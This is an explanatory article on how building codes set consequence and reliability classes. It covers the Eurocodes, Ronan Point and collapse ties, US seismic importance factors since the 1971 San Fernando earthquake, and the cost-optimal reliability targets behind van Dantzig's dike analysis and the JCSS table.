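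In the second generation of the Eurocodes, Annex B deals only with quality, which it divides into four scales: design quality, design checking, construction quality and site inspection. Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee that drafted the new EN 1990, points out in *The Second Generation Eurocodes* that how a country applies these scales depends on its legal system. For foundations and other works in the ground, the consequence class alone is a poor guide to how much care a project needs. Franzén and Batali explain in *2nd Generation of Eurocode 7* that engineers must also consider how complex the ground is and how it interacts with the structure. A modest building on unpredictable clay may need more investigation than a large one on sound rock.

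### Ronan Point and disproportionate collapse

On 16 May 1968, a tenant on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey block of flats in east London, struck a match to light the stove and set off an explosion of gas that had leaked into the flat. The blast pushed out the concrete wall panels that held up the corner of the building. The floors above fell, and their weight brought down the floors below, all the way to the ground. Four people died and 17 were injured.

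The explosion was fairly small. The building failed because its panels were weakly connected and the floors had no other way to carry their load once a wall was gone. Multiplying the ordinary design loads by 1.1 would have made the walls slightly better at carrying weight but would not have held them in place against a sideways push. Britain responded in 1970 with rules against disproportionate collapse, in which a small local failure spreads through a large part of a building. The first-generation Eurocode on accidental loads, EN 1991-1-7, has similar rules, which split CC2 into a lower and an upper group and recommend more protection at each higher level.

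| Class | Typical buildings | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Houses of up to four storeys, farm buildings | Nothing beyond normal design |
| CC2a | Offices, flats and hotels of up to four storeys | Horizontal ties |
| CC2b | Offices, flats and hotels of five to 15 storeys, hospitals of up to three | Horizontal and vertical ties, or a check that the building survives the loss of any one support |
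| CC3 | Taller buildings, stadiums for more than 5,000 spectators | A systematic risk assessment |

Ties are continuous lines of steel that hold a building together. If a column disappears, the beams on either side of it can sag and hang from their neighbours like a rope, provided the connections do not pull apart. For a framed building, EN 1991-1-7 sets the strength of an internal horizontal tie at

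0.8 × (permanent load + ψ × variable load) × spacing × span

with a minimum of 75 kN. The loads here are per square metre of floor, and ψ reduces the variable load because a full crowd is unlikely to be present at the moment of an accident. For the 6-metre beam above, with ψ at 0.5, the loads add up to 26 kN per metre of beam, and the tie force is 0.8 × 26 × 6, or about 125 kN. The steel beam can take this pull many times over, so the engineer's concern is the bolts and plates at its ends.

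In the alternative method, the engineer removes one column or one section of load-bearing wall from the calculation. The building must remain stable without it, and any collapse should stay within 15% of the floor area or 100 square metres, whichever is smaller, on each of two adjacent storeys. The engineer repeats this check on every storey, removing one column or wall section at a time.

Sometimes a building cannot pass this test, for example because one large column carries a whole corner. The engineer must then design that column as a key element, able to withstand an accidental pressure of 34 kN per square metre from any direction. Investigators estimated roughly this pressure for the explosion at Ronan Point. On a wall 3 metres high and 4 metres long, it produces a force of about 400 kN, the weight of about 40 tonnes.

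Engineers can apply the methods for CC2 without knowing what might destroy a column. The risk assessment for CC3 adds a search for particular hazards, foreseeable and unforeseeable, such as vehicle impacts, explosions and design mistakes. Unlike KFI, all these rules mostly accept that a column may fail and try to limit the consequences, which in effect makes the building's failure less like one in a higher class.

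The second generation of EN 1990 explicitly requires robustness, meaning that an unforeseen event should not cause damage "disproportionate to the original cause". But Formichi notes that EN 1990 treats most structures as robust enough if they follow the Eurocodes. Designers should add further measures when the relevant authority specifies them or the parties to a project agree on them. Countries can choose whether to use the annex that gives guidance on these measures. Much of the protection therefore depends on national law, even for tall buildings.

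### CC0, CC4 and the second generation

The new EN 1990 adds a class at each end of the scale. Van Den Eijnden and colleagues list its descriptions of the five classes and its target reliabilities. The consequence factor kF, in the last column below, replaces KFI and keeps the same recommended values for buildings.

| Class | Loss of life or injury | Economic, social or environmental harm | Target β for 50 years | kF |
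|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC4 | Extreme | Huge | None | None |
| CC3 | High | Very great | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| CC2 | Medium | Considerable | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| CC1 | Low | Small | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| CC0 | Very low | Insignificant | None | None |

The worse of the two kinds of harm decides the class. The way a member would fail may also affect it, since a brittle member can break before people have time to leave. The reliability targets have moved from Annex B to Annex C, which covers reliability analysis, and now depend directly on the consequence class, without a separate reliability class. The factor kF appears in the main table of partial factors for buildings, whereas KFI was an option in an annex. According to Formichi, the committee put kF in the main table to make clear how engineers should apply it.

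For CC0, designers may use the Eurocodes or other rules. The 2024 draft amendment in SIST's *Eurocode* (2025) gives examples for towers and masts. A mast can be in CC0 if the area is uninhabited and in CC1 if it is sparsely populated. A mast in a town is normally in CC2, but it moves up to CC3 if it is especially high or carries crucial telecommunications.

EN 1990 gives neither a target β nor a load multiplier for CC4. Continuing the other classes' steps of 0.5 would give it a β of 4.8, or a failure probability of less than one in a million over 50 years, and a load multiplier of perhaps 1.2. The first generation similarly left members that needed more than RC3 for individual consideration.

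Van Den Eijnden and colleagues advise a risk-informed approach for CC4. Engineers estimate the consequences of a failure and the cost of making one less likely, instead of looking up a β. They then work out two requirements. The first is a minimum level of safety, usually compulsory, based on what society is able and willing to spend on saving lives. The second is the level of safety at which the total cost over the structure's life is lowest, including construction, maintenance and the expected losses from failure. Engineers may also set limits on the risk to any one person and on accidents that kill many people at once. The JCSS model code similarly calls for a full cost-benefit analysis when consequences are extreme.

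This approach can lead to a stricter target than 4.3, but does not guarantee one. If extra safety is very expensive, the safety level with the lowest total cost might be lower than a simple extrapolation would suggest, and the minimum for life safety would then have to set the target. The result also depends on estimates of rare and very large losses, which are harder to check than the strength of a beam. A fixed β would be easier to enforce, but it could not reflect the differences among a few unusual structures.

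The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the same recommended β values and multipliers for CC1 to CC3. For most buildings, the change is therefore smaller than suggested by Germany's building institute, DIBt, which describes the new generation as tying the probability of failure more strongly to its consequences. The new classes mainly identify structures for which a standard multiplier doesn't make sense. Under EN 1990, those who choose a level of reliability should also consider public aversion to failure and the expense of reducing the risk, but the table of targets has no separate column for either.

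CEN amended the new standard in March 2026, adding rules for towers, silos, structures that support cranes, and coastal structures. Under the timetable in BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), every member country must adopt the standard by September 2027 and withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2028. Britain will withdraw its first-generation Eurocodes on 30 March that year. Until then, they remain the normal standards for British projects unless an authority or a project's specification requires otherwise. Designers may combine old and new volumes only if they are satisfied that the result is at least as safe as the old rules required. In Belgium, designers cannot use the new EN 1990 until the country publishes its national annex, according to Buildwise's *EN 1990:2023*.

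### National choices and disputes over classes

Denmark uses the recommended values of KFI but departs from EN 1990 in much else. Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) sets minimum annual β values of 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7 for the three reliability classes, compared with 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2 in the first-generation EN 1990. This difference comes mainly from the method of calculation. Danish calculations, like most American ones, use an extreme-value distribution for variable loads, which gives a lower β for the same beam. A Danish concert hall can therefore have the same minimum β as an office elsewhere, 4.7, and still be more reliable.

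The load factors differ as well. Danish engineers normally multiply permanent loads by 1.0 and variable loads by 1.5, and make a separate check with 1.2 on permanent loads alone. The 6-metre beam then has a design load of 38 kN/m in CC2 and 41.8 kN/m in CC3. Even the higher figure is below the 45 kN/m that EN 1990's recommended factors give for CC2. Denmark also sets its own factors for material strength, so these loads alone do not show which country's beam would be stronger. The safety margin in a given class depends on the rest of the national rules.

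Swedish rules under the first-generation Eurocodes instead used the highest of three safety classes as the baseline. Engineers left the loads unchanged in that class and multiplied them by 0.91 in the middle class and 0.83 in the lowest. The ratio between neighbouring classes was about 1.10, almost the same as with KFI.

Countries also disagree about which buildings belong in which class. The table in the first-generation EN 1990 lists office buildings as an example of CC2. In Denmark, a building that people regularly occupy is in CC3 if its top floor is more than 12 metres above the ground, which includes many five-storey office blocks. The Danish list of CC3 structures does not mention hospitals separately, so a literal reading allows a three-storey hospital to be in CC2, whereas the American table puts every hospital in its highest category. Danish hospitals with more than five storeys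 do face stricter checking.

The checking rules for Danish buildings use a further scale, the structural class, which runs from 1 to 4. According to Bygningsreglementet's *Indplacering i konstruktionsklasser*, guidance from the Danish building regulations, the class depends on the consequence class, the complexity of the structure and the industry's experience with that type. Designers always check their own work. In class 2, someone who did not work on the design must also check the assumptions behind it, and in class 3 that person must check all the documents. Class 4 adds a check by a third party with no financial or organisational link to the designers. Denmark also certifies structural engineers by class. In one of Bygningsreglementet's examples, a project needs an engineer certified to at least class 3 for the whole job, although each part of the structure gets only the checks for its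 own class.

It is not always clear which class a building belongs in. The Eurocodes became mandatory for Danish buildings in early 2009, and "consequence class" replaced the older term "safety class". Danish Standards' *Consequences classes for building structures* (2021) reports that both terms have left people unsure how to classify buildings, both during design and when authorities process a case. Danish Standards issued a new edition of this guidance in January 2024.

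Assigning a consequence class can be intricate, as an example from a webinar on Danish Standards' guidance, *DS/INF 1990*, shows. A nine-storey building contains shops and homes. The engineer counts 180 people in the assembly areas on the ground floor, which exceeds a threshold of 150, and 80 on the next floor up, so the two floors fall into different categories of use. The engineer then adds up weighted figures for the various floors to test whether the main structure belongs in CC3.

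Moving a building from CC2 to CC3 adds 10% to the design loads and usually brings more checking, and the developer pays for both. The developer therefore has a reason to argue for the lower class, and is most tempted to do so when the building is close to the boundary. Two blocks of flats with top floors at 11.9 and 12.1 metres put almost the same number of people at risk, but only the taller one has to meet the rules for CC3.

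## Where did the numbers come from?

In the 1970s, after an earthquake in California wrecked hospitals that people needed that morning, American engineers began multiplying the earthquake forces they used to design hospitals. Their codes did not specify an acceptable probability of collapse for hospitals until more than thirty years later.

### San Fernando and the first factor of 1.5

The earthquake struck the San Fernando Valley, on the northern edge of Los Angeles, on 9 February 1971. The most deaths were at a Veterans Administration hospital, where buildings from the 1920s collapsed and killed more than 40 people. Olive View Hospital, a few miles away, was almost new. Its psychiatric building collapsed, and its main building was left leaning too far to be repaired.

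Housner and Jennings (1977), in *Earthquake Design Criteria for Structures*, show the wreckage of Olive View alongside a concrete building at the Veterans hospital that survived strong shaking undamaged. They attribute the difference to the design criteria, which suited such shaking in one case and not in the other. They also reprint the earthquake rules of the 1970 Los Angeles code, as typical of the criteria for the newer buildings in the area. The minimum horizontal force was

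V = K × C × W

where W is the building's weight and K depends on the structural system. C falls as the building's natural period of vibration gets longer, and never has to exceed 0.10. For a six-storey frame with a K of 1.0, C is about 0.06, so the engineer designed for a sideways force of 6% of the weight. The formula had no term for what the building was used for, so an office and a hospital with the same frame had the same design force.

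California passed a hospital safety law in 1972, and it took effect the following year. Under this law, new hospitals must be able to go on treating people after a disaster, and the state took over the checking of plans and construction from cities and counties. The strength multiplier came by a separate route, through the Uniform Building Code (UBC), the model code that most western states used. The 1976 edition changed the formula to

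V = Z × I × K × C × S × W

Z stands for the earthquake zone, S for the soil and I for importance. The importance factor was 1.5 for hospitals, fire stations and other essential facilities, 1.25 for buildings used mainly for gatherings of more than 300 people in one room, and 1.0 for everything else. ASCE 7 has the same three values today, although the rest of the formula is different.

The values changed in between. The 1988 UBC cut the factor for essential facilities to 1.25 and removed the increase for assembly halls. That edition also rewrote the rest of the formula, so a hospital's design force did not simply fall by a sixth along with the factor. The factor for hospitals was still 1.25 in the last UBC, published in 1997. By then the NEHRP provisions had adopted 1.5, and the first International Building Code took that value in 2000.

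### The case against a multiplier

The NEHRP provisions originally had no strength multiplier. They grew out of the Applied Technology Council's *Tentative Provisions for the Development of Seismic Regulations for Buildings* (1978), usually known as ATC 3-06. About 85 specialists wrote it as a fresh start for American earthquake design, with funding from two federal agencies. They borrowed from the 1976 UBC but left out its importance factor.

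The Applied Technology Council's reason was that "increasing the forcing function alone does not necessarily increase the performance", where the forcing function is the design force. Engineers do not know exactly how the ground will move, how the building will respond, or how its materials will behave after they have yielded and bent back several times. The council accepted that larger design forces could compensate for these uncertainties, but thought it more feasible to make buildings absorb as much energy as possible without deforming more than their walls, pipes and equipment could tolerate. That ability depends mostly on detailing, such as how closely steel hoops surround the bars in a column, and on whether the builders follow the drawings.

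The damage at Olive View supports this argument. Columns with closely wound spiral reinforcement lost their outer concrete but kept carrying the floors, while columns with widely spaced ties shattered. Both kinds were in the same building and were designed under the same rules for force.

ATC 3-06 therefore protected essential buildings in other ways. In areas of strong shaking, they had to meet tighter drift limits and stricter detailing rules, and could not stand over an active fault. Their height limits fell from 160 to 100 feet for some structural systems and from 240 to 160 feet for others. The provisions also relied heavily on independent inspection, following the example of California's schools. The council attributed the schools' good record in earthquakes since 1933 partly to rigorous state supervision.

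The numbers in these rules had no firmer basis than a multiplier would have had. The council called the height limits arbitrary and the drift limits "consensus judgments". It first sorted buildings by use into ten groups, then five, and finally three. It set one boundary at four storeys, partly because model codes generally allowed timber-framed buildings up to that height. It left the list of essential facilities to local authorities because the choice had political and economic effects.

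Housner and Jennings objected to fixed rules for a different reason. They saw a building code as a consensus on how to design ordinary buildings. They argued that no simple rule of thumb can set the earthquake criteria for structures that differ in importance, cost, ease of repair and the consequences of failure. In their view, the engineer in charge should decide how much damage is acceptable at each level of shaking. This approach suits a large dam or a refinery, but a city that checks hundreds of designs a year needs something simpler.

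The council's objection is strongest against a multiplier used by itself, because a brittle column designed for 1.5 times the force is still brittle. If the detailing is good, extra strength should help. The council roughly estimated that shaking twice as strong as the design level would collapse 1 to 2% of buildings that followed its rules, and that shaking three times as strong would collapse 5 to 10%. If a building could survive 1.5 times as much shaking as an ordinary one, its chance of collapse at three times the design level would fall from 5–10% to 1–2%, the same as an ordinary building's at twice the design level. The dispute is over whether designing for 1.5 times the force lets a building survive 1.5 times the shaking.

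### Why the NEHRP provisions adopted one

The Building Seismic Safety Council, founded in 1979, turned ATC 3-06 into the NEHRP provisions and revised them every few years. It added an importance factor for the structure in 1997. According to the commentary in the Council's *Recommended Provisions for Seismic Regulations for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2003), the idea had been in the UBC for many years. The commentary's reason for the factor is that a structure that relies less on ductility should suffer less damage.

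This contradicts the 1978 position less than it may seem to, because the NEHRP provisions kept the tighter drift limits and the detailing rules and added the factor to them. The council describes the factor as one of several requirements that "attempt" to control how buildings in different groups perform, and offers no calculation that leads to 1.5.

The commentary in the Building Seismic Safety Council's *NEHRP Recommended Provisions for Seismic Regulations for New Buildings and Other Structures* (1997) lists three purposes for the provisions: to protect life in all buildings, to make buildings with a large public hazard perform better than ordinary ones, and to help essential facilities function after an earthquake. It notes that California's rules for hospitals and schools also protected property.

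A factor of 1.5 fits the modern provisions because they set the design earthquake at two-thirds of the maximum considered earthquake, and multiplying by 1.5 cancels that reduction. The 2003 commentary describes how the council expected each group of buildings to perform in both earthquakes.

| Group | In the design earthquake | In the maximum considered earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| I (ordinary buildings) | Badly damaged, but with a significant margin against collapse | Close to collapse |
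| II (many occupants) | Between groups I and III | Between groups I and III |
| III (essential facilities) | Safe to occupy, with very slight structural damage | Badly damaged, but with a significant margin against collapse |

An essential building is therefore meant to come through the larger earthquake in the same condition as an ordinary building comes through the smaller one. But the factor was already 1.5 in 1976, two decades before the two-thirds rule, so it cannot have come from this reasoning. At most, the reasoning helped justify returning to 1.5 after the UBC had settled on 1.25. The commentary's only requirement for group II is something in between, which 1.25 provides, but so would 1.2 or 1.3.

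### Were the collapse targets fitted to the factors?

ASCE 7's collapse targets of 10%, 5% and 2.5% closely match the importance factors, given the spread σ of 0.6 that the standard assumes. If a committee had chosen these targets first, engineers could have worked out the factors from them. Lowering the chance of collapse from p₁ to p₂ requires the building to survive more shaking, by a ratio of

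exp(σ × (z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve with p₁ and p₂ below them. The table below starts from a 10% chance of collapse.

The ratios match the importance factors of 1.25 and 1.5 only when σ is close to 0.6.

| Spread σ | Ratio needed for 5% | Ratio needed for 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.61 |
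| 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.72 |

The factors were in the 1976 UBC, and ASCE 7 had no collapse probabilities for its categories until 2010, so the factors can't have come from the targets. It is much more plausible that a committee worked out what the existing factors achieved and adopted the results as targets. The first version of the table supports this. The commentary to the 2010 edition gave 6% for category III and 3% for category IV, and the next edition changed these to 5% and 2.5%. With a σ of 0.7, factors of 1.25 and 1.5 give about 5.5% and 3.1%. With a σ of 0.6, they give 4.9% and 2.5%.

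The targets may have been fitted to the factors, but a committee could just as easily have chosen 5% and 2.5% by halving 10% twice. Either way, the factors agree with the targets because of the assumed spread and the assumption that the shaking a building can survive rises in proportion to its strength. The agreement is therefore not evidence that hospitals reach 2.5%.

The target for ordinary buildings, a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, can be traced in a similar way. Before 2010, the maps mostly showed shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which has a return period of about 2,500 years. Suppose that a building has a 10% chance of collapse at that level. With a σ of 0.6, its median collapse level is exp(1.28 × 0.6), or 2.16, times as strong. Suppose also that shaking twice as strong is 2ᵏ times as rare, and so on in proportion, where k describes how quickly strong shaking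 becomes rarer at the site. The yearly chance of collapse is then approximately

(1 / 2,500) × 2.16⁻ᵏ × exp(k²σ² / 2)

Over 50 years, this comes to 1.1% when k is 1, 0.9% when k is 2, and 1.0% when k is 3. Under these assumptions, ordinary buildings designed from the old maps already had a collapse risk of about 1%. The new target in effect kept that risk and made it more uniform from place to place.

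The 10% is itself very uncertain. The present curve for an ordinary building, extended to stronger shaking, gives a 21% chance of collapse at twice the design shaking and 45% at three times. In 1978 the Applied Technology Council guessed 1 to 2% and 5 to 10%. The two sets of provisions define the design shaking differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. ASCE 7's 10% is also an upper limit, and FEMA expects the chance of collapse for real buildings to be lower. Even so, two expert groups describing well-built American buildings differed by a factor of ten or more at twice the design shaking. The slopes of their curves agree much better than the levels, with the 1978 guesses implying a σ of about 0.55. The slope matters for importance factors because it determines how much a given increase in strength reduces the chance of collapse.

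### Who decided that the risk was acceptable?

The Applied Technology Council was unusually open in its 1978 report about how little information it had. The report puts the chance that a single building would collapse in 50 years at between 0.1% and 1%. For 100 similar buildings in one city, it puts the chance of at least one collapse at 5%, and for five such cities at 15%. The chance for a city is less than 100 times the chance for one building because the same earthquake shakes all the buildings. The Council called these estimates very crude and published them to show what influences the risk and to allow a comparison with other dangers.

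For that comparison it used two earlier works. Wiggins had found that the risks people take more or less knowingly, such as driving, kill about 200 in every million people exposed each year. Starr had concluded that the public wants involuntary risks to be smaller, perhaps by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Together these suggested an acceptable earthquake risk of 0.01 to 1 deaths per million people a year. That range is too wide to help set an importance factor, because its ends differ by a factor of 100, while an importance factor of 1.5 changes the calculated chance of collapse in a given earthquake by a factor of about four.

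The council also estimated how often disasters would occur under its rules. For 50 cities with 100 moderately large buildings each, it expected an earthquake to cause a collapse that killed about 100 people roughly once in 33 years. So far as the calculation was valid, the council took this as a sign that the rules were not unduly conservative.

The report says that acceptable earthquake risk is a matter of public policy, which a government body should decide by weighing the available protection, its cost and the effects of a catastrophe. No American law defined an acceptable number of deaths, and the report observes that politicians hesitate to endorse any number above zero. They do make such choices indirectly. When Long Beach, California, was drawing up rules for its existing buildings, the city council considered several options, each with a stated risk of death, and chose one with a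 higher risk than the others.

In 1978, the council could not have weighed the cost of a safer hospital, because engineers had too little experience to estimate it. The council expected its provisions to add less than 1% to the average cost of a building, but said only that the increase might be greater for buildings that had to keep working after an earthquake.

In the late 2010s, engineers and seismologists reconsidered acceptable risk as one of the main topics of Project 17, a review of the earthquake design maps that the Building Seismic Safety Council ran with FEMA and the US Geological Survey. The 2020 provisions that followed still use a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years for ordinary buildings, with the same exception near very active faults. That level of risk is close to a rough estimate from 1978, despite four decades of improvements in data and computers.

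### Europe: a calibrated centre and round steps

European targets also date from the 1970s. Ligtenberg worked on them in 1971, and the European concrete committee, CEB, took up the subject later in the decade. The clearest early table is in a 1978 report from NKB, the Nordic committee on building regulations. It sets an annual failure probability according to how serious the consequences would be and how a member would fail, with the corresponding β in brackets.

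| Consequences | Gradual failure, with reserve strength | Gradual failure, without reserve | Brittle failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 1 in 1,000 (3.1) | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (4.3) |
| Serious | 1 in 10,000 (3.7) | 1 in 100,000 (4.3) | 1 in a million (4.75) |
| Very serious | 1 in 100,000 (4.3) | 1 in a million (4.75) | 1 in 10 million (5.2) |

Every step in the table, across or down, is a factor of ten. A cost calculation would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, because neither the harm from a failure nor the cost of preventing it rises by the same ratio at each step. The committee probably chose powers of ten for their simplicity.

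Later European values resemble this table. Denmark's minimum values for one year, 3.8, 4.3 and 4.7, are almost the same as the middle column. Those in the first-generation EN 1990, 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, are close to the column for brittle failure. EN 1990 uses equal steps of 0.5 in β instead of round steps in probability, but the two are nearly equivalent at this level. Going from 4.2 to 4.7 makes failure ten times less likely, and going from 4.7 to 5.2 makes it 13 times less likely.

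The rounding is clearer in the 50-year values, which EN 1990 gives as 3.3, 3.8 and 4.3, again in steps of 0.5. If failures in different years are independent, the middle one-year value does convert to 3.8, but the other two convert to 3.2 and 4.4. Steps of 0.5 over one year should therefore become steps of about 0.6 over 50 years. The differences hardly matter in practice, but they suggest that someone calculated the middle row and then added and subtracted 0.5 in both columns.

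The values in the middle row are better supported. Code writers in the United States and Europe set the general level of safety by calibration. They calculated the β of structures built to existing codes and chose a target close to it. In the United States, Ellingwood, Galambos and two colleagues did this in 1980, adopting a β of 3.0 for ordinary members under dead load with live or snow load, 2.5 where wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. ASCE 7 still uses 3.0 as its target for gradual failure in an office. In Europe, an annex to the first-generation EN 1990 says that long experience of building was the leading basis for most of its partial factors, with statistics as the alternative.

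Calibration draws on a large body of evidence, because millions of buildings designed to the old codes have stood for decades and few have failed through simple overload. If the old margins had been too small, more buildings would have fallen down, but engineers cannot tell from the buildings that stay up whether a smaller margin would have done just as well. Most of the older codes also gave the floors of a grandstand and an office the same safety factors. Committees could therefore learn little from the β of such structures about how much safer the grandstand ought to be, and had to choose the steps between classes by judgement.

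### How much was derived?

Some of the numbers follow from others by calculation, such as the old American importance factors for wind. The 2005 edition of ASCE 7 had a factor of 1.15 for hospitals and, away from hurricane coasts, 0.87 for barns. In Peterka and Shahid's relation between wind speed and return period, the 100-year wind exerts 1.14 times the pressure of the 50-year wind, and the 25-year wind 0.87 times. The factors therefore amount to designing hospitals for the 100-year wind and barns for the 25-year wind. The conversion is sound, but the decision to double or halve the return period was a choice.

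The other values divide in the same way. Calculation gives the load for a chosen β or return period, as on the present snow maps. Calibration to existing buildings gives the general safety level for ordinary structures, both in the American β of 3.0 and in the 1% chance of collapse in earthquakes. The differences between classes are mostly committee judgement: the tenfold steps in the Nordic table, the 0.5 in β, the 10% in KFI, and the 1.25 and 1.5 for earthquakes.

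Experience is unlikely to correct these judgements, because the differences they make are too small to see. Eurocode 8's recommended factor for hospitals is 1.4. On the American collapse curve, that would give a hospital a 3.3% chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake, compared with 2.5% for a factor of 1.5. Engineers would need records from several thousand hospitals designed to each factor, all shaken at that level, to tell those two rates apart.

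## What increment would balance the cost of safety against the cost of failure?

Committees chose most of the steps between classes by judgement, but engineers can also calculate what they should be. Extra strength costs money and makes an expensive failure less likely. At first, each addition saves more in expected losses than it costs. Later additions save less because there is less risk left to remove. The total of building cost and expected losses is lowest when the last addition saves as much as it costs.

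### The cheapest margin

Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, reduces the problem to one equation for the total cost of a structure:

C = C0 + C1·X + n·Cf·exp(−X/a)

C0 is the part of the construction cost unrelated to safety, X is the margin, and C1 is the cost of one unit of margin. The annual failure probability is exp(−X/a), Cf is the cost of a failure, and n is the structure's life in years, so the last term is the expected loss over that life. Each time X grows by the constant a, the failure probability falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

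The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

C1 − (n·Cf / a)·exp(−X/a) = 0

Rearranging gives the best annual failure probability, and taking logarithms gives the best margin:

P = a·C1 / (n·Cf)

X = a·ln(n·Cf / (a·C1))

The best probability of failure is inversely proportional to the cost of failure, and the best margin grows only with the logarithm of that cost. Suppose a is 0.1, a unit of margin costs 10, and the period is one year.

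| Cost of failure | Best failure probability | Best margin | Cost of the margin | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.15 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.38 | 13.8 | 1 |

Each tenfold rise in the cost of failure adds the same 0.23 (a × ln 10) to the margin. The expected loss stays at a·C1, which equals 1, whatever a failure costs. This is because adding 0.01 to the margin costs 0.1 and cuts the failure probability by about a tenth, so it pays for itself only if the expected loss is at least 1.

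A margin that is too small costs more than one that is too large by the same amount. If a failure costs 100,000 and the designer keeps the margin of 0.92, the expected loss is 10 and the total (leaving out C0) is 19.2, compared with 12.5 at the optimum. If a failure costs 10,000 and the designer uses 1.15, the total is 11.6 instead of 10.2. The shortfall therefore adds nearly five times as much to the total as the excess does. A designer who is unsure of the cost of failure should lean towards the larger margin.

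### What the formula implies for beams and dikes

The extra strength a beam needs for a given reduction in failure probability depends on σ, the combined uncertainty in load and resistance. With lognormal distributions, reducing the annual failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million requires raising the reliability index β by about 0.49, which takes 10% more strength if σ is 0.2. The Eurocodes' 10% step between classes is then close to the optimum if a failure in the higher class costs about ten times as much as one in the lower class.

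Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora reached a similar result with a more realistic model in *Economically Optimum Structural Design*. They combined a lognormal strength, a fairly steady self-weight and a variable load whose yearly maximum has a coefficient of variation of 50%. For three levels of failure cost, they looked for the strength that gave the lowest total cost over 50 years, with future losses discounted at 3% a year. They expressed the cost of failure as the ratio ρ, the cost of construction and failure together divided by the cost of construction alone.

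| ρ | Best relative strength | Best β for 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 3.27 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 3.89 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 4.43 |

Each tenfold rise in ρ divides the optimal failure probability by about 11, close to the factor of ten that the simple formula gives. The extra strength needed is 8% for the first step and 6% for the second.

In the formula, the cost of failure matters only relative to C1, the cost of extra margin. A large stadium holds many more people than a village hall, but it is also much more expensive to strengthen. If both costs rise a hundredfold, the best probability and margin don't change. This partly justifies coarse classes that group very different buildings, although more people are still at risk in the larger ones.

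This reasoning predates most reliability targets. In February 1953 a storm flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people, and the government asked a commission how to prevent another disaster. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956), one of the commission's mathematical advisers, calculated the best height for a dike. Records from Hook of Holland since 1888 showed that the frequency of high tides fell exponentially with height, halving about every 25 cm among the storms most likely to cause disaster. This is the exponential tail in Vrouwenvelder's equation, with height as the margin. If the property behind a dike doubles in value, the best dike is therefore about 25 cm taller, whatever the property was worth before.

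TU Delft's *Optimization Example* gives the commission's figures for South Holland. A flood would cost 24.2 billion guilders, and each extra metre of dike 40.1 million. With a net interest rate of 1.5%, the best dike was 5.83 metres high, with a flood probability of 1 in 125,000 per year. Politicians later chose a design water level with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. By the formula, a dike designed to that level would be about 80 cm lower than the best one.

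The value behind a dike also grows with the economy. In van Dantzig's analysis, the best probability of flooding was the same after each round of heightening. Eijgenraam finds in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that when the economy grows, the expected yearly loss should stay roughly constant instead, so the probability of flooding should fall as the potential damage rises.

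### The JCSS table

The JCSS model code has a table of targets that designers can use instead of solving an equation for every building. It gives an annual β and the matching failure probability for each combination of three levels of consequence and three costs of safety.

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences (ρ below 2) | Moderate consequences (ρ from 2 to 5) | Large consequences (ρ from 5 to 10) |
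|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

The columns use the same ratio ρ. An office block that cost 10 million euros to build and would cost another 20 million if it collapsed has a ρ of 3, which puts it in the middle column. JCSS regards the middle cell of the table as the most common design situation.

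The rows account for the cost of extra safety, which most building codes leave implicit. Vrouwenvelder notes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that codes may allow for it indirectly by treating existing buildings differently from new ones. Strengthening an existing building usually costs far more than designing the same strength into a new one, so JCSS advises a lower reliability target for existing buildings. The optimal target can therefore be stricter for a new building than for an old one, even if a collapse would kill the same number of people.

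The table is based on a fuller version of the cost equation by the German engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz, which Köhler (2020) sets out in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*. Rackwitz assumed that the owner rebuilds after every failure and whenever the structure becomes obsolete. In effect, n becomes 1/(γ + ω), where γ is the interest rate and ω is the fraction of structures that become obsolete each year. With 3% interest and a typical life of 50 years, γ + ω is 0.05, so n is 20 rather than 50. The best failure probability is therefore two and a half times higher, because losses in the distant future count for less.

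The table is only a rough version of this calculation. From the middle of the first column to the middle of the last, ρ rises about fivefold, so the formula would make failure about five times less likely, whereas the table makes it 10 to 20 times less likely. JCSS calls the values tentative and says they come from simple example structures. Choosing a row is also hard because the table does not precisely define "large" or "small" costs of safety. In *Target Reliability II* (2025), course notes for engineers, Köhler proposes that designers instead read β from a graph, using the actual costs, interest rate and uncertainty.

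The Eurocodes' one-year target for an ordinary building is 4.7, which makes failure about ten times less likely than the table's 4.2. Köhler found no record of how 4.7 was derived, and considers it inconsistent with attempts to derive targets from costs or life safety. Different assumptions about the distribution of loads could explain some of the gap, but cost optimisation still doesn't support the European figure as it stands.

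### Large uncertainty and extreme consequences

Even if the designer follows JCSS's advice to lower the target when uncertainty is large, poorly understood loads still call for a much larger margin. In the example where a failure costs 10,000, raising a from 0.1 to 0.3 in the equation increases the best margin from 0.92 to 2.43. The best failure probability also rises, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, because each further reduction costs three times as much.

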